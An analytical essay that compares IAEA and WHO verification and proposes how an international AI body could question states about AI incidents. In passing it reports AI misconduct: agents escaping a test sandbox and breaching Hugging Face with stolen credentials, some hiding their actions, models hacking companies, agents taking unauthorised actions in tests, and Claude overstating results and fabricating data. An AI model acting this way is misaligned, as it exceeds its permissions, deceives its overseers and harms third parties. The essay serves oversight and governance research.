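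The agency has sometimes detected forgeries. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Member states had supplied the documents, and agency staff had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government.

Iran is a harder case. In 2018 Israel published papers that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and its prime minister named another suspected store, at Turquzabad. Inspectors later took their own samples there and at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles. A foreign intelligence service could plant such particles at three sites, but it could forge a document far more easily. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, told the board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation. UN News (2025) reports that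 he concluded the three sites were part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. He also accused Iran of trying to "sanitise the locations", according to The Nightly's *Iran not complying with nuclear obligations, UN watchdog says*.

The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, so the timing does not show that the finding caused it. But a government deciding whether to answer the agency will notice that a state that had supplied evidence against Iran then bombed it.

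Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks and has since kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that holding Iran responsible for the interruption blames the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. The IAEA's board again called access "essential and urgent" in its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The board had acted without a vote in 1993, but this time 21 states voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that in November Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT.

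Physical samples can show whether a tip is true, but not which tips an intelligence service withheld. The agency can reduce the resulting bias by buying its own satellite images and reading open sources, though a state with better satellites will still influence which countries face the hardest questions.

### The IAEA and WHO compared

| Point | IAEA | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline | A list of nuclear material, which inspectors can test | No such list; at best, earlier surveillance data |
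| Right of access | Yes, but the state has to open the gate | None |
| Route to the Security Council | The board must report non-compliance | None under the IHR |
| Evidence from rival states | Often needed to find hidden sites | Seldom needed; doctors, charities and the press supply much of it |

North Korea's own declaration mattered most in this case. The government had said that it separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and laboratory tests could contradict that claim. WHO usually has no such earlier claim to test, and a health ministry can fit its first account to whatever WHO already seems to know.

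The inspectors' right of access did not get them into the two sites, but it made North Korea's refusal a breach. Tanzania broke no rule when it declined a second Ebola test in 2019, so WHO could only report that the test had not happened. Some draft AI treaties include inspection rights, which would at least make it a breach for a government to refuse an AI body's inspectors.

The effect of a report to the Security Council depends on whether its permanent members agree. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. Both can veto any measure, so Council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

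WHO can be independent of rival states' intelligence services largely because patients, relatives and nurses may talk about an outbreak. By contrast, few people outside the army can see what lies under a military building. If a secret AI project were just as hidden from outsiders, an AI body might have to choose between using a rival state's evidence and having no evidence at all.

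## What leaks, developer disclosures and open-source signals can show about AI

Outsiders learn about some AI incidents without intelligence from a rival state. AI companies publish accounts of accidents and misuse involving their own systems, employees talk to journalists and safety groups, and researchers study satellite images of data centres. An AI body could use any of this material to question a government, provided the material is specific enough to support a precise question. WHO's November 2023 request to China for laboratory results from particular clusters of sick children is a fair model.

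### Anthropic's report of a spying campaign

In mid-September 2025 the American company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its AI model, Claude. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts involved as it identified them, and notified the authorities and the affected organisations. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

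This is good evidence that somebody used Claude for hacking. Anthropic had the account records, and a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product does the attackers' work. (It had some reason to present the story in a particular way, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence and Anthropic sells AI.)

But even a developer can't always rely on its own records. Anthropic found that Claude had often overstated its results during the campaign and had sometimes made up data. If Claude reported obtaining a password, somebody still had to check whether the password worked.

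The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected a shorter online account, which had said the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second, to say thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction doesn't change the main finding, but if an AI body had copied the first figure into a question to Beijing, China could truthfully have denied that any such attack took place.

Outsiders had the least evidence about who was responsible. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state, but *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times report in The Star, notes that the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or who the 30 targets were. It may have had good reasons, because such details can help hackers avoid detection and victims often want privacy. Anthropic itself could see only what the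 group did with Claude.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded on 14 November. In its transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics but still called the accusation groundless. He added that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. The reporter had wrongly described a campaign against Anthropic itself and mentioned no date or target that Lin could have looked into.

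China responded in much the same way in September 2026, when three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American AI models. A ministry spokesperson urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (La Nación, 2026). If Beijing rejects every accusation in these terms, whether from a company or a government, its denials are almost no evidence for or against the accusations.

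Anthropic's report would therefore give an AI body little basis for questioning China. The body could ask whether any state agency had ordered operations against certain organisations in September 2025, but it would first need their names from Anthropic, and it could not check the answer. It would do better to ask the governments of the countries where the targeted organisations were, because their investigators could examine the victims' computers.

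Under the IHR, WHO sends its request to the state where the event is reportedly happening. But a hacking campaign can have its operators in one country, the AI company in another and the victims in several more, so an AI body's rules would have to specify which of these governments must answer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

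About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

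OpenAI has given few details about the dismissals. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

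NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three regard OpenAI's reasons as pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as his job. Wang says the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive email by accident, reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

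Both accounts could be partly true. A company has a fair complaint if its staff discuss sensitive work in disappearing messages, because it can no longer check what they disclosed. But the letter also says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR investigation during the investigation, and an outside investigator needs frank contacts inside the company. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without OpenAI's evidence, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

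None of the three admits to leaking anything. On 1 September the news site The Information had published an article about security concerns over a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. The three deny being the article's source and say they don't know who was.

Their letter nevertheless mentions that Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in "monitorability" in Astra-class models. Monitorability is how well people, or other software, can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes down. So somebody who worked on the problem has confirmed that it existed, but only OpenAI could say how large the drop was and what caused it.

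Another disclosure by insiders would support a more specific question. In October, twenty Democratic members of the US House wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. According to Constantin, their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. An AI body could ask the US government to find out whether and when OpenAI received these warnings, and what it changed as a result. OpenAI could answer from its own records, and a false answer would be risky because at least two employees would know it was false.

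Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone now decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since the staff warnings became public without OpenAI's help, and a company whose servers have been attacked can report it. But the dismissals may well make other employees more cautious, much as Zaki's departure from Jeddah could have discouraged other doctors. The three dismissed employees also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR among four outside organisations that will assess it from the inside.

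### Legal protection in California and the European Union

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry and recommended clear protection for whistleblowers. Three months later California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

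The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish them for reporting a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

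METR and newspapers are not on this list. A safety researcher who told the attorney general about a catastrophic risk would have a good claim to protection under this act, but one who told METR the same thing would have a much weaker claim. Korbak and his colleagues say they were doing the work OpenAI had assigned to them, and they don't present themselves as whistleblowers.

The European Union's protection is broader in some ways. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act, or straight away if they face a risk of retaliation or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone for reporting has to prove that it had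 another reason. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so the directive may not protect somebody who reveals a dangerous practice that no rule forbids. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

Neither law names an international AI body as a place to report. An employee who wrote to such a body might have less protection than one who wrote to a national regulator, unless states changed their laws when they created the body. Doctors who write to WHO are in a similar position, as Davies complained.

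### Estimating the size of a data centre from outside

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI says China has plenty of electricity, and attributes the gap to Huawei making far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia and to Huawei's best chips doing less work for the same energy.

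The chips in a data centre can't be seen from above, but they give off heat, so the site needs cooling equipment in proportion to the electricity it uses. For large sites, Epoch AI generally estimates the power supply from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of this equipment, then works out how many chips that much power could run.

A hypothetical site shows how errors can build up. Suppose the cooling equipment suggests a supply of 100 megawatts, of which 80 reach the computers. If each chip and its share of the server needs 2 kilowatts, the site can run 40,000 chips. But if the supply could be anywhere from 80 to 120 megawatts, and each chip could need 2 or 3 kilowatts, the same pictures would fit anywhere from about 21,000 to 48,000 chips. The building might also be half empty, if its owner installed power and cooling before the chips were available.

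Errors of this size would not change the main conclusion about Horinger. If its true capacity were double the estimate, it would still have only about a seventh of the capacity of Colossus 2. Drawing conclusions about China as a whole from one site is riskier, because developers can spread their work over many smaller ones. Satellite pictures also can't show whether the computers are training a dangerous new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle.

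This kind of evidence avoids some of the trouble the IAEA had with American pictures of North Korea. Another research group can buy images of the same place and check the estimate, so nobody has to trust an intelligence service. China could still hinder this method by covering the cooling equipment, though unusual efforts to do so might attract attention.

The estimate would support the most precise question of the three cases: how many AI chips does Horinger contain, and how much power do they use? Huawei certainly knows, and the Chinese government could find out, since the site depends on the electricity grid. But a power modelled on Article 10 would cover incidents, so it would not apply to a large data centre unless something had gone wrong there. China has also made no declaration that the estimate could contradict. The question would become useful if states agreed to declare or limit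 their large data centres, as some treaty proposals would have them do.

### Incident databases and their biases

Public databases of AI incidents seem comparable to the news that WHO collects through EIOS. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of them and submitted a test incident to each. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, and the AIAAIC Repository, which also collects controversies, held 905. Anyone can submit an entry to either database, and reviewers check entries before publication. Submission is voluntary, and submitters gain nothing from it.

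Four named contributors had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Most of the reports behind its entries came from American and European media, including 143 from The Guardian. AIAAIC listed 47 per cent of its incidents under the United States and 6 per cent under China.

Some of that difference may be real, since American companies had released many of the most widely used AI products. But a free press and English-speaking contributors would produce a similar pattern even if incidents were equally common in both countries. An AI body that relied only on these databases would send most of its questions to the country that already publishes the most, and few to countries where newspapers cannot report on a state-backed laboratory.

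The entries also differ greatly in seriousness. Agarwal and Nene found one entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and another about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Whether these count as incidents depends on the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm or an infringement of rights, while the AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near misses. Neither database contained enough information to judge severity consistently.

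The databases have grown since 2024, but entries based on press reports will rarely give an AI body its first warning. Such entries are probably more useful for showing whether something similar has happened before. For example, three separate entries about agents breaking out of test environments would make a new leak about a fourth case more believable.

### When the government does not know the answer

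A health ministry that receives a verification request can usually learn a good deal by telephoning hospitals, ordering tests at the national laboratory and sending its own doctors to the affected province. With AI, the evidence is often on a private company's computers, and the government may have neither copies of it nor staff who can interpret it.

| Case | A question an AI body could ask | Government asked | Who is likely to know |
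|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Did investigators find an intrusion at this organisation in September 2025? | The target's | The target, and perhaps Anthropic |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | How much of its testing did OpenAI monitor, and when did staff warn of gaps? | United States | OpenAI |
| Horinger, 2026 | How many AI chips are on the site, and how much power do they use? | China | Huawei, and the grid operator in part |

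In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security incidents, including the relevant logs. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) reports that both companies replied but neither disclosed as much as the lawmakers had asked for, and that OpenAI did not release its logs. The lawmakers' letter had no legal force, so the companies were free to refuse. A US official trying to answer an AI body's question would be in the same position without the power to compel companies to respond.

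Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge. According to NPR, some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done that summer. If an AI body had asked about such an incident before the company discovered it, the company could have told its government that nothing had happened, and the government could have passed this on, both in good faith. China's answer about influenza in December 2002 went wrong in much the same way.

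The company may also have the evidence but not have noticed it. In October OpenAI tested its new monitoring software on a replay of the Hugging Face incident, and the software raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Constantin. The result suggests that there were warning signs to find and that a question from outside could have prompted somebody to look, although software built after an accident will naturally do well at detecting that accident.

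Companies can act much faster than governments once they notice a problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated alerts bring in researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like Article 10, a government would have 24 hours to reply, but it would first need to obtain this information.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then test the model extensively, obtain documents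 and get some access to its internal workings.

Such a law would let a government answer many questions it can't answer now. But Ortega's proposal covers models that a company has released to the public, so an accident while testing an unreleased model could fall outside it. The 24 hours also begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so the proposal doesn't help with incidents nobody at the company has noticed.

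California's law gives developers more time. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. California may pass the reports to the federal government but does not have to. Federal officials could therefore be unaware of an incident that state officials already know about, just as Canada's federal government depended on Ontario for its SARS data.

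The European Commission is in a stronger position because, according to The Next Web, it has been able since August 2026 to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU market. A developer that wants to keep selling in Europe has a good reason to answer the Commission's questions, even if its records are in California. For some incidents, an AI body might learn more by asking the EU than by asking the company's home government.

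### How far to trust a leak that passes screening

An AI body would have to screen its tips, as WHO does, and even a fairly good screening process can pass more false reports than true ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of leaks are true, and that screening passes 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. Out of 100 leaks:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 90 | 100 |
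| Passed by screening | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Set aside | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Only 8 of the 26 leaks (31 per cent) that pass screening are true. Screening has tripled the chance that a leak is true, but false leaks were so much more common at the start that they still outnumber the true ones.

At those odds, a private question can easily be worthwhile. The AI body would make 18 needless inquiries to catch 8 real incidents, so asking is justified if the benefit of catching one incident outweighs the burden of a little over two needless inquiries. Each inquiry takes a government and a company some hours of work and probably causes some annoyance. A public accusation would be wrong more than two times in three and could do lasting damage to an innocent company. To be right nine times out of ten, the AI body would have to cut the share of false leaks that pass from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

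The result also depends heavily on how many leaks are true before screening. If only 2 per cent are true, perhaps because AI tools have made documents easy to forge, fewer than 8 per cent of the leaks that pass the same screening will be true. A company's report about its own accident deserves much more initial trust. If 70 per cent of such reports are accurate, 90 per cent of those that pass will be accurate.

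A second, equally good check raises the figure for leaks from 31 to 64 per cent if it draws on separate evidence. The claim that OpenAI's staff warned executives before the Hugging Face breach appears in both a newspaper report and a letter from members of Congress, but the letter cites the newspaper. Both therefore rely on the same two employees, so the letter would not give an AI body a second check.

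## Proposals for an international body that could question states about AI

No international organisation appears to have the power to make a government answer a question about an AI incident. Existing bodies assess research, compare testing methods or track incidents. Researchers have drafted parts of a stronger system, but none of their drafts would let an international body act on an unofficial report by asking a government a question that it must answer by a deadline, as WHO can under the IHR.

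### What the existing bodies do

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. It also has a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has met in Geneva. Several countries' national AI institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests through their own network. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes these bodies as places for discussion, shared evidence and common standards. It mentions no power to question a government.

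The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as an incident reporting tool. It can show that something has reportedly gone wrong, but the government concerned has no duty to confirm or deny the report.

The World AI Cooperation Organization might one day go further. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. The signatories named in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. The organisation's stated aim, to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, is broad enough to fit either a training programme or a regulator. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)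 reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational, and that China was the first member to approve the agreement.

Governments seem more willing to attend meetings than to tell one another about accidents. The World Internet Conference assessed public evidence from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that more than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

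### Which governments would hear of an incident

A government can answer a question about an incident more quickly if the company involved has already had to report it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such reporting requirements in the European Union and 19 countries, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. They left out the United States and China, where most of those developers are.

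They broke a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what kind of event triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to somebody who fails to report. If any part is missing, they argue, the authorities cannot enforce the duty in practice. They found that:

- ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany;
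- the other ten, one of which is the EU itself, yield only 27 provisions on reporting, including recommendations and bills that have not passed;
- 19 of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report;
- outside the EU, no company that builds general-purpose models is under a binding duty, already in force, to report serious incidents.

The EU accounts for five of the 27 provisions. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" or risk a fine, but the act doesn't specify a number of days. South Korea's binding law on AI developers provides no channel for reporting incidents. The country's financial regulator asks banks and other financial firms to report some AI incidents immediately, but this guidance is voluntary.

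Governments are even less likely to hear about near misses. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The World Internet Conference, using a different sample and a broader test, found stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only about a quarter of its 24 countries.

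A government might therefore often first learn of an incident from an AI body's question. That would make the question more useful, but the government would have to start its inquiries with no information of its own. It might also miss a pattern across incidents, since Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a body responsible for combining reports about different companies' models.

### Deciding which incidents need an international response

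Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a way to decide when an incident is too large for one country to handle. They drew on the IHR as well as rules for aviation, nuclear accidents and banking, and tried their criteria on ten documented AI incidents and invented variations of them. Somebody who applies the criteria works through these questions:

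1. Does the event count as an AI incident?
2. Is it one of a few kinds that need an international response immediately?
3. If not, how much harm has it already done?
4. If the harm is still below the threshold, could it spread across borders?
5. Could permanent damage in one country hurt others?

The result is a full international response, an alert that offers help or information, or no action. The thresholds are adjustable, so governments with different risk tolerances could use the same questions.

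The second question matters most for a theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The developer may see the copying but will rarely see what the thief does next, so if a rule requires proof of harm first, the response may come too late. Gomez and colleagues would therefore require an immediate response if somebody steals the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, or if an AI system escapes its developer's control or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The precedent is the IHR's short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that states must always report to WHO.

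The tests also showed that developers' reports are not enough. A Russian disinformation campaign linked to the GRU, the country's military intelligence service, left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors found it. This supports letting an AI body use as wide a range of sources as Article 9 allows WHO to use.

The criteria only sort incidents that somebody has already detected. Gomez and colleagues don't say which institution would apply them, and they don't propose requiring governments to answer questions. An AI body could use the criteria to decide when to question a government, but it would need other rules to get an answer.

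### A draft treaty with deadlines and inspections

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and believe that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban the largest training runs and put large groups of AI chips under inspection. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would collect evidence.

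Almost anyone could report a violation to the technical body, confidentially or anonymously. The draft treaty protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report in good faith, along with relatives at risk. It cancels secrecy agreements that would stop them from reporting and obliges member states to offer asylum. Disclosing a protected person's identity without authority would violate the treaty. Zaki, the microbiologist who lost his post in Jeddah, would have been much safer under rules like these than under the IHR.

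Another clause could undo much of this protection. The technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received, and could not "filter or withhold" any of it. Read literally, the clause would give each government even the reports its own engineers made about its own country's laboratories. The clause would need to expressly exempt informants' identities, and perhaps any document that could reveal them.

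When one state raises a concern about another, the state under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. This procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a clarification. If the answer does not settle the matter, the state that raised the concern can take it to the Executive Council. The Council can ask the technical body for more documents and, if it finds a violation, order extra monitoring or call for sanctions. It can also recommend that states take "protective actions", which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes.

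An informant's report does not start the 36-hour period. The Council may request more information in response, but the draft sets no deadline for that request. The Council may also call for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles, which would help stop people from removing chips but would do little to stop anyone inside from deleting records.

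The Council must agree to an inspection by consensus, so its initial members, the United States and China, could each block an inspection on their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. These limits might make the treaty easier to sign, but they weaken it most in the countries with the largest AI companies.

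The penalties could also discourage frank answers. A country that admits an outbreak to WHO risks losing trade and tourists. Under this treaty, a government that admitted to a secret training run could be attacked, so it would have a stronger reason to deny it.

### What insiders can add

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how feasible different ways of checking a treaty are and how long they would take to develop. They rate whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. They give a medium rating to a technical method of proving that the model being tested is the same one the company uses, and estimate that it would take one to four years to develop. They also describe shared, anonymous channels for reporting misuse and security breaches, which could build trust without revealing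 the most sensitive details.

These estimates assume that governments strongly want an agreement. Building the reporting channels would also be difficult, since Scher and Thiergart want them to withstand intense state surveillance. An email address for reports is easy to set up in a year, but it wouldn't give an engineer in a closely watched laboratory nearly enough protection.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that other countries can encourage whistleblowers without the suspected state's consent. A state can respond by keeping a secret project small or cutting its staff off from outsiders. Regular interviews would make this harder, but inspectors need the state's permission to hold them.

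Money can also encourage people to come forward. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement. An AI body that could only ask questions would collect no fines, so its members would have to fund any rewards.

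| Proposal | Who may report | Who must answer | Deadline | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | Developers, with added evidence from intelligence services, journalists and others | Nobody | None | Not covered |
| Scher and colleagues | States, and individuals in confidence | A state, if another state raises the concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to clarify | The Council may investigate, and may call for sanctions if it finds a violation |
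| Scher and Thiergart | Whistleblowers, interviewed staff and users of shared incident channels | Left to a future treaty | Left to a future treaty | Left to a future treaty |

### Articles 9 and 10 rewritten for AI

An AI body's founders could combine Article 9's wide choice of sources with Article 10's deadlines. They would have to change several clauses, because AI companies hold most of the evidence and one incident can involve several countries. The table gives one possible version.

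| IHR clause | Version for an AI body | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1: WHO may consider unofficial reports | The AI body may consider a report from anyone | No change |
| 9.1: WHO assesses the report by epidemiological principles | Staff assess it by published criteria, such as those of Gomez and colleagues | AI has no equally settled method |
| 9.1: WHO informs the state where the event is reportedly happening | The AI body informs the state with legal authority over the developer, and may also question states that hold other evidence | The developer, the computers and the victims may be in different countries |
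| 9.1: WHO consults the state and attempts verification before it acts | The same, but the attempt has failed if no reply arrives within 24 hours | The IHR do not say when an attempt has failed |
| 9.1: WHO may protect a source only where "duly justified" | The AI body protects every source who has not agreed to disclosure, and passes on a summary instead of the document | A memo can identify its author |
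| 9.2: States report certain risks they find outside their territory | A state reports evidence of a serious AI incident abroad, such as a stolen model on a server at home | Stolen software can cross borders unnoticed |
| 10.1: WHO must ask about a possible PHEIC | The AI body must ask about stolen weights, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, and may ask about other incidents | AI has no equivalent of a PHEIC |
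| 10.2: The state replies and gives available information within 24 hours | It acknowledges within 24 hours and gives the government's and the company's information within 72 | The government may have to obtain records |
| 10.3: WHO offers help | The AI body offers technical investigators, whom the state may decline | No real change |
| 10.4: WHO should tell other states after a refusal, if the risk justifies it | The AI body must tell them in confidence that its question is unanswered, but withholds details that would help an attacker | A government could otherwise hope for silence |

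The 72-hour limit is a compromise. Engineers may need a day or more to search a company's logs, but a longer limit would give a dishonest company more time to prepare its story. As soon as the government receives the question, it should therefore order the company to preserve its records.

That order requires a clause with no close counterpart in Articles 9 and 10. Each member would have to give a national authority the legal power to make developers keep records, hand over specified information within 48 hours and let their staff speak to investigators. The law would also have to penalize false answers. Without such a law, a government would have a duty to supply the company's information but no means of obtaining it.

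Companies and laboratories already meet tighter deadlines in other fields. Ortega notes that American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, and must describe the incident and its timeline. A developer should be able to give a similar first account of a theft, even if a full investigation takes weeks.

### A leaked memo about stolen weights

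Suppose a news site publishes a memo, apparently written by a security manager at an AI developer in country X. The memo says somebody copied the weights of the company's most capable unreleased model over a weekend in May. The company refuses to comment. Staff at the AI body check that the model exists and that the dates are plausible, but they cannot tell whether the memo is genuine.

A theft of these weights is on the list of events about which the AI body must ask, so it sends X a confidential request:

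- Did anybody copy, or try to copy, these weights without permission in May?
- Did the company find any other unauthorised access to its models that month?
- If somebody took weights, how complete was the copy, and where did the data go?
- What has the company done to limit the danger?

The second question is included in case the memo is wrong. If the thief took a different model, X could truthfully deny the theft the memo describes. In 2002, China similarly gave an accurate answer about influenza that did not reveal SARS.

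The next table shows how the same request might proceed with and without a law that lets X compel the company to answer.

| Hour | X can compel the company | X cannot compel the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI body sends its request | The AI body sends its request |
| 3 | A ministry orders the company to keep its logs and answer within 48 hours | A ministry telephones the company and asks for help |
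| 20 | X acknowledges the request | X acknowledges the request |
| 50 | The logs show a large transfer to a rented server in country Y | The company's lawyers write that it does not discuss security |
| 70 | X confirms the theft in confidence and names Y | X replies that it has no information about a theft |
| 74 | The AI body questions Y and warns other states | The AI body still does not know whether the memo is true |

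X answers truthfully within 72 hours in both columns, but its answer is useful only if it has legal power over the company. In the right-hand column, the AI body could only tell other states that X had been unable to get the company's records.

Existing reporting laws might not have helped X either. California's act treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because it also relies on confirmed harm.

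Even the better answer would come too late to prevent the theft. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the file is one terabyte, which a thief could copy in about two and a quarter hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. An answer on the third day could still help, because Y could seize the server, companies that rent out AI chips could look for the stolen model, and other developers could check whether the same method would work against them.

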